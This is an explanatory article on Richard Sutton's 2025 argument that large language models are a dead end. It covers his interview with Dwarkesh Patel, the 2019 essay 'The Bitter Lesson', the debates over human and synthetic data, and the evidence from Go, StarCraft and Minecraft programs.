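# Richard Sutton's 2025 argument that large language models are a dead end

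## The interview, the people and the argument in outline

Richard Sutton, a founder of the branch of machine learning called reinforcement learning (RL), argues that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and similar systems, are a dead end. He made the case in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), which Patel released on 26 September 2025. An LLM is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. RL studies systems that learn by acting, observing what follows and changing their behaviour to obtain more reward. Sutton holds that a system trained to imitate text has no goals and does not learn from what happens to it, and that researchers who begin with such a system begin in the wrong place.

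Sutton has worked at the University of Alberta since 2003. In *Richard Sutton*, Patel credits him with inventing many of the main techniques of reinforcement learning and introduces him as the winner of the 2024 Turing Award, which Patel likens to a Nobel Prize for computer science. Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that use growing computation have eventually outperformed methods built on human knowledge. Patel is an interviewer and says he is not an AI researcher. In the conversation, he represented the people who build language models and defended the view that an LLM could be the foundation for a system that then learns from experience.

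The two spoke in Edmonton, in the studio of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, and Patel lists the recording at 66 minutes. The phrase "dead end" is Patel's. He uses it in his title, his introduction and the heading of the first chapter, but Sutton never uses it in the transcript. Sutton says that trying to get by without a goal is "starting in the wrong place", though he also calls the success of neural networks at language surprising and impressive. His praise went further in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. There he describes LLMs as a big scientific breakthrough and puts the fluent use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", but he objects that people treat that part as the whole.

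The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy responded to the interview on 1 October in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). Patel revisited it on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 4 October in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, published a long commentary within about a week of the interview. In his roundup *AI 136: A Song and Dance*, he adds that Sutton answered on Twitter that Mowshowitz had misinterpreted him too badly for the commentary to be taken seriously. Sutton partly blamed his own lack of clarity, but did not say what Mowshowitz had misread. The interview ended with Sutton's belief that AI or augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now, but his argument about language models does not depend on this belief.

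### How developers make a language model

A language model reads and produces text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random.

Pretraining is the first and longest phase. The network receives a stretch of existing text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares this output with the token that really came next and shifts the weights slightly, so that the real token would have received a higher probability. For a text made up of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training pushes down the quantity

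$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris". The token "Paris" adds about 1.6 to the sum if the network gave it a probability of 0.2, but about 0.1 if the probability was 0.9. Developers repeat this over an amount of writing that Patel, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, says is equivalent to tens of thousands of years of human experience.

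Supervised learning is learning from examples that give the correct output for each input. In pretraining, the correct output is whatever the writer put down next. This makes pretraining imitation learning as well, meaning supervised learning in which the correct output is what a demonstrator did. Sutton relies throughout on the point that the training signal contains information about what a person produced in a given situation, but not about whether producing it was a good idea.

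A pretrained network continues documents and is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it on demonstrations, a smaller and more carefully chosen set of questions or instructions paired with good responses. Fine-tuning uses the same training method as pretraining and changes only the data. Karpathy notes that these data are also human and curated.

Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. Developers supply problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass certain tests. The model writes an attempt, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens. The program checks the result and assigns a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was, which in the simplest case is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes the kinds of attempt that earned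 a reward more probable. The model has no demonstration to copy at this stage and can arrive at solutions that nobody showed it, although people still choose the problems and build the checkers.

After that the developer deploys the model, and in most cases the weights then stay fixed. The model can still adapt to its current input. If a user pastes in three examples of an unusual format, the model will usually follow that format in a fourth. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the weights, so the adaptation is lost once the examples drop out of the input, unless the product has stored notes and feeds them back in.

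Continual learning, by contrast, happens during normal use, with no separate training phase. A few products have moved towards it. Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's who has founded a company with him, acknowledged on the Sequoia Capital podcast that two models from the coding firm Cursor have changing weights. As he understands it, Cursor gathers data from many users and makes one update from the whole batch. It uses a batch because updating an ordinary network on one new example at a time damages what the network has already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

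### How a reinforcement learner works

A reinforcement learner repeats one loop for as long as it exists. It receives a sensation, takes an action, receives a reward along with the next sensation, and acts again. Sutton calls this stream of the learner's own sensations, actions and rewards "experience", and he describes intelligence as changing the actions to increase the rewards. The learner finds out what followed from the action it took, but nobody tells it which action would have been correct.

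The designer, or evolution, determines what counts as reward. Sutton's examples are winning for a chess player and nuts for a squirrel. For animals in general, he names pleasure and the avoidance of pain, and he would add some reward for understanding one's surroundings better.

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. A chess program that learns only from the final result has to work out which of forty moves deserves the credit. Temporal-difference learning, one of the techniques for which Sutton is known, handles this with a value function $V$, a learned prediction of how well things will turn out in the long run from the present situation. After each step the learner computes

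$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after the step, $r$ is the reward just received, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Say the value function puts the chance of winning at 0.50, and the player then captures a piece, after which the estimate is 0.65. The game is not over, so $r$ is 0, and with $\gamma$ set to 1 the difference $\delta$ is 0.15. That rise reinforces the capture at once, long before the end of the game, and it also pulls the earlier estimate upwards.

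Reward is only a small part of what the learner can use. It can also learn which events tend to follow others, and what will happen if it acts in a certain way. For Sutton, all knowledge consists of statements like these about the stream of experience. Because the stream keeps coming, the learner can keep testing and correcting those statements, with no separate training phase.

### The premises

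Sutton makes his argument in parts while answering Patel's questions, mostly in the first fifteen minutes. Put in order, it has six premises.

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. Sutton takes over a definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, for whom intelligence was "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". A system without goals is, in Sutton's words, just "a behaving system". Goals also do a second job in his account, since without one a learner has no sense of better or worse and so nothing to improve towards.

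2. Predicting the next token is not a goal. Patel proposed it as the goal that language models have. Sutton answered that a goal has to involve changing the world. Tokens arrive, the system predicts them, and its predictions have no influence on which tokens arrive. However accurate it becomes, it has brought nothing about.

3. Without a goal there is no ground truth, and so text cannot supply a real prior. Ground truth is what actually happens or is actually correct, against which one can check a prediction or an action. A prior is what a learner starts with before it learns from its own experience. Patel had suggested that imitation gives a model a good prior, a stock of reasonable approaches that later training can refine. Sutton replied that prior knowledge is an initial belief about the truth, and that the language-model framework has no truth for the belief to be about. A model says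 something in a conversation, and nothing in its set-up defines what the right thing to say would have been, so no feedback can tell it whether it was right. In reinforcement learning the right action is the one that brings reward. People can therefore give a reinforcement learner knowledge in advance, and the learner can check whether that knowledge is any good.

4. Language models predict what people would say and cannot predict what will happen. A world model, or transition model, is a system's knowledge of what will happen next if it takes a given action. People have such models, and an LLM, on Sutton's account, mimics people without acquiring one. The next token is the model's own next move, whereas a prediction about the world would concern what comes back in response. Patel objected that one can ask an LLM how a user is likely to reply and get an answer. Sutton granted the answer but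 denied that it is a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model will not be surprised if the user replies differently. By surprise he means an adjustment: something unexpected happens, and the system changes as a result.

5. Language models do not learn during use. They learn from training data, and nobody supplies data of that kind in the course of ordinary life. Sutton thinks the hope behind LLMs is to teach a system everything beforehand, so that it need not learn anything later. He considers the world far too large for that. No training set can contain the habits and preferences of the particular people with whom a system will end up working.

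6. Methods that learn from experience will scale further than language models and replace them. The supply of human text is finite, while an agent that learns from its own actions produces new data whenever it acts. Patel asked why developers could not start from an LLM and add experience afterwards. Sutton conceded that nothing in principle makes it harmful to begin with human knowledge. In practice, he said, it has always turned out badly: researchers become locked into the approach that uses human knowledge, and people with more scalable methods overtake them. He offered the psychological part of this explanation as speculation.

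These claims need different kinds of support. Whether next-token prediction counts as a goal depends a good deal on how one defines the word. The claim about priors depends on the answer, since Sutton derives the lack of ground truth from the lack of a goal. Whether a deployed model's weights change is an engineering decision, which a developer could alter next year. The forecast about scaling rests on the history of AI research. It could come true even if language models have goals and world models of some sort. It could also prove wrong if they have neither but are still a useful first stage.

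Patel's summary above the transcript includes only part of this argument. He writes that LLMs cannot learn on the job, however large they grow; that continual learning will require some new architecture; that an agent built that way will not need a special training phase; and that the present approach will become obsolete. He leaves out goals and ground truth. The omission matters because if a language model updated its weights as it worked, the objection in Patel's summary would no longer apply, but Sutton could still ask what the model was trying to achieve and how it could tell whether an update had made it better.

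## The 2019 essay and the charge of irony

Sutton's forecast that learning from experience will overtake language models rests on a view of AI's history that he set out six years before the interview. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws on 70 years of research to argue that general methods that use growing computation win "by a large margin". Sutton posted the essay on 13 March 2019, before the race to build ever larger language models took off, and it does not mention language models. On the Sequoia Capital podcast he said that he had given a talk on the theme a year earlier and was not responding to anything in particular happening in 2019. He had in mind his long experience of the field, including the years of symbolic AI, when researchers wrote what they knew into programs as explicit symbols and rules.

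### What Sutton argued in 2019

Sutton's argument starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which he generalises to a continuing exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation. If that cost halves every two years, the same money buys nearly three times as much computation after a three-year project and 32 times as much after ten years. Researchers who need a result within the project treat computation as fixed, so using their own knowledge of the subject looks like one of the few ways to do better. Sutton thinks relying on that knowledge is reasonable in the short run but a mistake over any longer period.

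His first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive, deep search of possible continuations. With roughly 35 legal moves at each turn, looking $d$ turns ahead without shortcuts means examining about $35^d$ positions. A faster machine can therefore search further ahead even if its builders learn nothing new about chess. Most computer-chess researchers had instead tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game. Sutton recalls that they "were not good losers" and that they dismissed the result as brute force and objected that people do not play that way.

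Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. Researchers had put great effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, and Sutton writes that all of it proved "irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search at scale. Learning mattered more in Go than it had in chess, because Go programs learned a value function by playing against themselves.

The other two examples are speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, statistical models of sequences that need much more computation, and the statistical entrants won. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation. In computer vision, early researchers looked for edges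 or simple solid shapes, or designed the features that a program should extract from an image by hand. Modern networks perform much better with only a few general assumptions, chiefly convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image.

Sutton finds the same sequence in all four fields. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which always helps at first and is personally satisfying. Progress then flattens, and the breakthrough comes from people who took the opposite approach and scaled up computation. Researchers become locked in, as he later told Patel, because the two approaches compete for their time, they become committed to whatever they have invested in, and a method full of human knowledge tends to become complicated in ways that make it worse at using more computation. The lesson is bitter because the winning method beats one that people preferred.

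Sutton concludes that researchers should rely on search and learning, the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He also argues that they should stop looking for simple ways to describe what minds contain, such as simple accounts of space or objects, because that content is endlessly complex. Instead, they should build in only the methods a system needs to find and capture this complexity for itself. At the end of the essay, he says he wants agents "that can discover like we can" rather than agents "which contain what we have discovered".

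### How the essay became an argument for language models

Pretraining seems to fit this advice very well. One general learning procedure runs over a huge amount of text, nobody programs in any grammar, and the results improve as computation grows. Karpathy reports that the essay has become "a bit of biblical text" among the people who build the most advanced LLMs. They judge whether an idea is worth pursuing by asking whether it is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will automatically benefit from additional computation. They assume that LLMs pass this test easily, and their evidence is the scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model improves as developers use more computation on it.

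The phrase has also spread to investors. Sonya Huang, a host of the Sequoia Capital podcast, told Sutton that it might be the phrase she hears most in her meetings. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) reposted the essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* the day after Patel released the interview. He wrote that GPT-type models had proved the lesson much truer than Sutton would have dared to imagine, but he also asked where its limits might lie. Patel gave Sutton the builders' view that people had used the essay to justify scaling up LLMs because they saw no other scalable way to apply huge amounts of computation to learning about the world.

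This led to the charge of irony. In *Ghosts vs. Animals*, David Aronchick imagined the model builders admitting that "the guy who wrote our Bible just told us we're doing it wrong." Karpathy was also amused, but thought Sutton had a point.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who dates his own criticism of LLMs to 2019, celebrated in *Game over for pure LLMs*, written minutes after he read a tweet summarising the interview. He said his name could replace Sutton's in the summary with no other word changed. He called Sutton "the patron saint of scaling" and described him as the latest in a line of prominent converts that included Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis. Marcus's later post *Game over. AGI is not imminent* listed Sutton's agreement among the blows to LLMs in 2025 and called it "seismic". Marcus added that Sutton had thanked him for his critiques.

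Marcus and Sutton agree on what is wrong with large language models but, as Marcus himself says, on very little about what to do instead. Marcus favours innate constraints and neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, whereas Sutton would put more weight on reinforcement learning. Innate constraints are much the sort of thing that Sutton told researchers to stop building in in his 2019 essay. Marcus had always thought the essay overstated, and he was about to criticise it in a lecture at the Royal Society when the interview appeared.

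It is also doubtful that Sutton had switched sides. He and David Silver, his former student who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, had already described agents that advance solely through action and feedback. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* presented their paper as building on the 2019 essay. In that essay, Sutton endorsed scaling computation through search and learning. Other people extended this to scaling language models, and whether they were right to do so depends on what he meant by human knowledge.

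### Two meanings of "human knowledge"

The phrase can mean structure that researchers build into a system by hand, such as a rule about pawn formations or an edge detector. It can also mean data that people wrote and from which a system learns by some general method. An LLM has very little hand-built knowledge of its subject matter, but it could not exist without the written data. LLMs are therefore one of the lesson's great successes if the phrase has the first meaning, but could become the next bitter disappointment if it has the second.

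Anna Rogers (2026) argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that Sutton was clearly writing about the knowledge of the researchers who build the systems. Most of his essay supports this reading. He describes researchers who draw on "their human knowledge of the domain", and warns against "building in how we think we think". Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, in its summary for economists, also takes this knowledge to mean specialised human expertise.

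The passage on speech recognition is even harder to reconcile with the second meaning. Sutton says that deep learning methods rely "even less on human knowledge" and, in the same sentence, that they learn from "huge training sets". Those sets consisted largely of recordings that people had transcribed, just as the standard training sets for vision consisted of photographs that people had labelled. If data made by people had counted as human knowledge in 2019, these systems would have been poor examples of the lesson. His advice that the search for good approximations should be "by our methods, not by us" also describes pretraining fairly well, since no engineer decides what each weight stores.

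The closing wish, however, suggests that the essay's objection also covers learning from human data. A network trained on the internet contains much of what people have discovered, even though it absorbed this from web pages and no programmer typed it in. The example of self-play supports this reading too, because a program that plays against itself makes its own data, and AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, learned Go without any human games. Still, Sutton's reason for the wish is that building in our discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works, which is again a complaint about researchers. The objection to human data is a natural extension of the essay, but a reader in 2019 could easily have missed it.

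Rogers thinks that the board games misled readers. A program playing a game can freely generate data, choose which situations to learn about, and get information of uniform quality. Somebody has to write text, however, and developers must train on whatever exists, the quality of which depends on the writer's motives. She therefore thinks scaling has increased the dependence on handcrafted knowledge and reduced researchers' control over it.

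She also describes a practice that makes the two meanings hard to keep apart. Developers train models on different selections of text and keep the selection that does best on benchmarks chosen in advance. Rogers sees this as replacing the old habit of writing hundreds of rules by hand with collecting hundreds of examples of each pattern. This covers common patterns but misses rare ones, and because nobody knows which are missing, developers repair the failures one at a time. Karpathy finds "a lot of humanness" at every stage of making an LLM, down to the engineers who tune the mixture of tasks for reinforcement learning. He concludes that LLMs fall short of the essay's ideal but may be "practically" bitter lesson pilled, at least compared with most of what came before.

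### Sutton's own answer

When Patel raised the builders' reading, Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether LLMs are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they clearly use massive computation and will go on scaling "up to the limits of the Internet", but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He then matched them to the sequence in his essay. The more human knowledge developers put in, the better the model does, "so it feels good". If systems that learn from experience overtake LLMs, as he expects, LLMs will become another case of human knowledge giving way to computation.

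In 2026 he expressed the same view more evenly. On the Sequoia Capital podcast he called LLMs a positive example of the lesson because they allowed enormous scaling, since a developer could just "drink in the internet", but also a negative one because the finite supply of text later begins to hold them back. In a lecture at MIT on 13 May he said "we just have to see" whether an opposing approach will eventually supersede LLMs, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

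He had also tried, in a post on X, to restate the essay in 26 words, which he repeated loosely from memory for his Sequoia Capital hosts. The first half was "Don't be distracted by human knowledge as AI traditionally has been many times." The second half was to focus on methods that will scale with computation, such as search and learning. He added that this is no argument against fancy algorithms, provided that they scale. When the host Alfred Lin suggested "rather than scaling with data", Sutton changed it to "rather than scaling with human input". His complaint is about where the data come from, since an agent that learns from experience also needs vast amounts of data.

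Patel came to a related reading after the interview. He now took the lesson to be about finding the techniques that use computation most effectively and scalably, rather than using as much computation as possible. He pointed out that most of the computation that goes into an LLM is used to run it after deployment. If the model's weights are fixed, none of that computation changes what the model has stored. An LLM could therefore be a poor example of the lesson even if human text never ran out.

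Sutton's answer also weakens his own argument, because it makes the lesson compatible with either outcome. LLMs could stay ahead and be remembered as a general method that won by scaling, or be overtaken and be remembered as the human-knowledge approach that reached its plateau. Sutton therefore can't use the lesson to predict which will happen. The four historical cases make a plateau plausible, but he needs his claim about the supply of text as evidence that LLMs in particular are heading for one.

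### The limit on human text

The link between text and computation is easy to write down. By a common rule of thumb, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. Suppose a developer can afford 100 times as much computation and divides the increase equally between the two. The network then becomes ten times larger and needs ten times as much text. Once the developer has used all the suitable text, $D$ can no longer grow, and extra computation can go only into a larger network trained on the same text, or into reading the same text again. Both help for a while, with falling returns. In her slides, Rogers turns this against the idea that computation is the whole story: if it were, scaling a language model would not require more data as well.

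The supply of text still grows, but only as fast as people write, and the supply of computation has grown far faster. Sutton's premise is sound to that extent. How soon the limit matters is less clear, and he gives no quantity or date when he makes the point in the interview or on the Sequoia Capital podcast. He says there that the world is "massively bigger than everything we've stored on the internet", which would be true even if the remaining text lasted for decades. LLMs could become very capable before reaching a distant limit, so the size of the world alone does not establish that they are a dead end.

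### Synthetic data

The usual reply is that developers can generate synthetic data, which are training examples that a program produces, often a simulator or another language model. The big laboratories are counting on such data to get past the limits of the internet, so Huang asked Sutton on the Sequoia Capital podcast whether generating them is a general method that uses computation. Sutton said no and called the idea "a big mistake".

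He reasons that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. He and his colleagues in Alberta call this the big world hypothesis. Any program that generates the data will be small by comparison, and its data will describe a small world that differs from the real one. Sutton told his hosts that what mattered to him at that moment was what they were thinking, which he could not learn from synthetic data. The same is true of the friction and wear in a particular robot's motors.

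Javed, Sutton's co-founder, objected on different grounds. He argued that anyone can write a program that generates synthetic data, including data that would make a model worse, so someone has to choose the good data. At present people do this, and Javed considers it the bottleneck. Huang answered that the loss curve is enough to choose between datasets, since developers can train on each and see which gives the smaller error. Javed replied by asking who would generate the data if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on holiday. He gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. To train it on synthetic data, developers would first have to hire experts who understood the problem well enough to simulate it, and no amount of other data would remove that need.

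Huang then brought up self-driving cars. As she understood it, several newer companies train mostly in simulation and adjust for real roads afterwards, and this has worked very well. Javed did not dispute the result, but he asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator. He expected that they had several times trained the system, found that the simulation differed too much from real driving, and corrected the simulation. Each time, the engineers got the feedback from the world and passed it on to the system by rewriting the simulator.

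This shows that people are still involved, but not that their involvement severely limits progress. A few engineers can write a generator that runs without them for as long as anyone pays for the computation. People also wrote the chess program that beat Kasparov, and Sutton counts that program as a victory for computation. Javed's argument is strongest where every new task needs a new generator and new expertise, as with the drone. It is weaker in mathematics and programming, where one checking program can grade attempts at very many problems.

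Rogers instead draws the boundary between form and facts. Synthetic text can improve a model's command of form, she argues, because a developer can generate any number of summaries to teach a model what a summary looks like. But the facts in those summaries must keep coming from people, and any model that produces synthetic text itself learned from human writing. She thinks a system must depend on people wherever human knowledge is a large part of what it is supposed to model, and that it is sensible to credit and reward those who contribute that knowledge.

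Javed would rather take people out of the process. He sees value in learning from simulation, so long as the agent builds the simulator from its own experience and corrects it when its predictions fail. An error in a simulator built by engineers lasts until an engineer notices it. Rogers worries that when an agent learns from real experience, someone has to bear the consequences of its mistakes. If a company let its customer-service chatbot learn on the job, she points out, the customers would suffer from its errors.

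## Go programs and the use of human games

Sutton told Patel that starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad" in practice, because researchers get locked into that approach and others overtake them. Patel replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast about a week later, using the example of two programs that play the board game Go. AlphaGo learned from human games and was superhuman, while AlphaZero learned without them and was even better. Patel took this to mean that human data is not necessarily harmful, and he thinks it just stops helping much with enough scale.

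Sutton claims that starting with human data leaves programs worse off and makes their builders slow to change course. Researchers can test both claims with games, since they have built some game-playing programs with human data and some without.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. DeepMind's AlphaGo chose its moves by tree search, which means trying out possible continuations on a simulated board. Neural networks guided the search by suggesting promising moves and estimating who was ahead. DeepMind trained these networks on millions of moves by human experts, then improved them through self-play. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

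AlphaGo Zero, its successor, was given only the rules and started with random moves. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion by 100 games to 0. It had trained on about five million games of self-play, which took three days according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). ZME Science reported that after 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger version of AlphaGo, by 89 games to 11.

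The 100–0 score doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, because DeepMind had also redesigned the networks and the search. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used much the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and some hand-designed inputs. Its heavy defeat suggests that starting from human games no longer helped and may have been a handicap, although AlphaGo Zero's 40 days of training could account for part of the gap.

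DeepMind also trained a network only to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but it played worse. This is a small example of Sutton's objection to imitation, since the network was trained to copy the experts' mistakes too. Patel, however, was defending imitation followed by reinforcement learning. DeepMind trained AlphaGo this way, and it became stronger than the experts it had copied.

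The next program, AlphaZero, extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single network that takes in a position and gives a probability $p_a$ for each possible move $a$, along with an estimate $v$ of the final result. A tree search uses these outputs to look further ahead and returns an improved set of move probabilities, $\pi_a$. The program picks moves for both sides from these until the game ends. It then scores the result $z$ as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and adjusts the network to reduce

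$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small term that discourages large weights. The first part pulls the estimate towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The second part has the same mathematical form as the quantity that pretraining reduces in a language model. In that sense AlphaZero also learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search, which gets better as the network does. The human text that a language model imitates does not improve along with the model.

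In Go, AlphaZero played 21 million games against itself in 34 hours and then beat the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40. In chess, it trained for nine hours and 44 million games, then won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a leading chess program full of handcrafted knowledge. In shogi, it won 90 of 100 games against the champion program Elmo and lost eight. The training times were short, but the training took a great deal of computation. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the games, so one such chip would have needed about 19 years to do the 34 hours of work on Go.

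The formula also shows an error in the interview. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo waited for the final outcome of each game, whereas AlphaZero used temporal-difference learning. That technique would move $v$ towards the estimate at a later position, but in the version that Silver and colleagues describe, $v$ moves towards $z$, the result at the end of the game, so AlphaZero waits for the outcome too. Its search does something related by passing estimates from later positions back to earlier ones, but $v$ does not learn from them directly. The error does not affect Sutton's argument about human data, because AlphaZero used no human games. A better example of his technique is TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's earlier backgammon program, which Sutton described as the precursor of AlphaGo.

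DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, which limits what these victories show. Patel relayed his friend Toby Ord's observation that MuZero, a later DeepMind program, also produced a specialist for each game, and asked whether reinforcement learning can only learn one thing at a time. Sutton answered that DeepMind had never set out to build one agent for all the games. He said that a person lives in one world, and that chess and Atari games are just different situations within it. This answers the objection in principle but gives no example of such an agent. Sutton went on to say that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere", meaning that no current method reliably makes learning in one situation carry over well to another.

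### StarCraft and human replays

AlphaStar, DeepMind's next major game program, went back to human data. It plays StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, construct buildings and fight with armies in real time while seeing only part of the map. Vinyals and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained it to imitate recorded human games. DeepMind (2019) reported in January of that year that imitation alone produced an agent that beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games. That opponent plays at about the level of a human gold-league player, well below the professionals.

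The agents then improved through reinforcement learning by playing one another in a league. They still used human data at this stage, as each agent received a summary of a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which to construct buildings, and learned to follow it. By October AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server, according to DeepMind (2019), and had reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races.

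Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents with parts of the method removed. The agent trained without human data was far weaker than those trained with it. They attribute this to the difficulty of discovering new strategies. An agent that fights well with ground forces benefits from aircraft only after it has built the right buildings in the right order and learned to control the aircraft. That takes thousands of steps, and every half-learned attempt along the way makes it more likely to lose. Human replays show complete strategies that already work. An agent trained from scratch for much longer might have caught up, but with the amount of training DeepMind gave these agents, starting from human data was a large advantage.

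### Minecraft with and without human players

Minecraft is a second test, because two groups taught programs to find diamonds in it, one with human data and one without. The player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world and has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone with it, smelt iron and make an iron pickaxe before mining a diamond. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

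In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) wanted to train a network on the many online videos of people playing Minecraft. These videos show the screen but not which keys the player pressed, so the researchers paid contractors to play while a program recorded their actions. They trained one network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to work out each action from the frames before and after it, and used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video. They then trained a second network on the labelled video to predict the player's next action from what had happened so far. This second stage is close to pretraining a language model, with key presses and mouse movements in place of words.

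The imitating network could make a crafting table but got no further. Baker and colleagues trained it further on videos of the early game and then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It then obtained diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players given the same objective obtained diamonds 15% of the time and the pickaxe 12% of the time. Training on human videos therefore did not limit the program to human performance at finding diamonds, though it still made the pickaxe much less often than people did.

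Without the videos, reinforcement learning earned almost no reward and the agent never learned to collect logs reliably. Gathering one log requires about 60 attack actions in a row. If an agent that acts at random attacks half the time, its chance of doing this is $(1/2)^{60}$, or about one in a billion billion. To preserve what the network had learned by imitation, the researchers also needed a penalty that kept it close to its original behaviour. When they removed the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes. They think the network was forgetting later skills, such as making tools, while it was still learning to chop wood.

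Seven months later, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, a different method that found diamonds without any human recordings. *Nature* later published the paper as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. DreamerV3 learns a model of its surroundings from its own experience. One network predicts what will happen after each action, a second estimates how good the outcome is, and a third learns to choose actions by practising inside these predictions. Every agent the team trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps. Training took nine days on one graphics processor, while OpenAI's pretraining stage took nine days on 720 older processors. DreamerV3 still needed far more practice than a person does. At the game's normal speed, 100 million steps would last about 58 days, while expert players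 find a diamond in 20 to 30 minutes, according to Scientific American (2025).

The two Minecraft results are not directly comparable. OpenAI's agent used the mouse and keyboard as a person would. Hafner and colleagues took a set of actions from a research competition and changed how blocks break, so that the agent did not have to hold a key down as long. They also measured whether each agent ever found a diamond during training, whereas Baker and colleagues measured how often a trained agent found one. But easier controls do not fully explain DreamerV3's success, because several other strong methods also started from scratch in the same setting and none found a diamond.

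Hafner then returned to human recordings in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025). The paper's agent, Dreamer 4, is not allowed to practise in the game. It learns a model of Minecraft from OpenAI's 2,541 hours of recorded contractor play, starts by imitating the players, and then improves by reinforcement learning inside the learned model. It found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes. Imitation from the same starting network did worse at every milestone, and the gap was larger for the harder ones. The researchers ruled out practice in the game with robots in mind, because trial and error with a half-trained robot can be slow and unsafe.

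### When learning from scratch won

| Program | Reward | Simulator | Human data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Winning | Exact rules of Go | Millions of expert moves, then self-play | Beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Winning | Exact rules of Go | None | Beat AlphaGo 100–0 after 3 days and AlphaGo Master 89–11 after 40 days |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Win, draw or loss | Exact rules of each game | None | Beat three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 and lost no games to Stockfish |
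| AlphaStar (2019) | Mainly winning | The game itself | Replays at the start, human strategies throughout | Ranked above 99.8% of players; far weaker without human data |
| OpenAI's Minecraft agent (2022) | Items leading to a diamond pickaxe | The game, with ordinary controls | About 70,000 hours of video and 1,962 hours of contractor play | Diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes; almost no reward without pretraining |
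| DreamerV3 (2023) | Items leading to a diamond | The game, with easier controls, and a learned model | None | Every agent found a diamond within 100 million steps |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | Items leading to a diamond | A model learned from recordings | 2,541 hours of play | Diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes |

Learning from scratch had its clearest successes in Go, chess and shogi, where conditions were unusually favourable. The rules are short and exact, and DeepMind gave them to AlphaZero in full, so it could always work out which position would follow a move. AlphaZero could also generate games quickly, playing about 170 games of Go a second. A program can score every finished game without human judgement. Even two players who move at random eventually produce a winner, so the learner can learn from its first game. As it improves, self-play continues to provide an opponent of matching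 strength.

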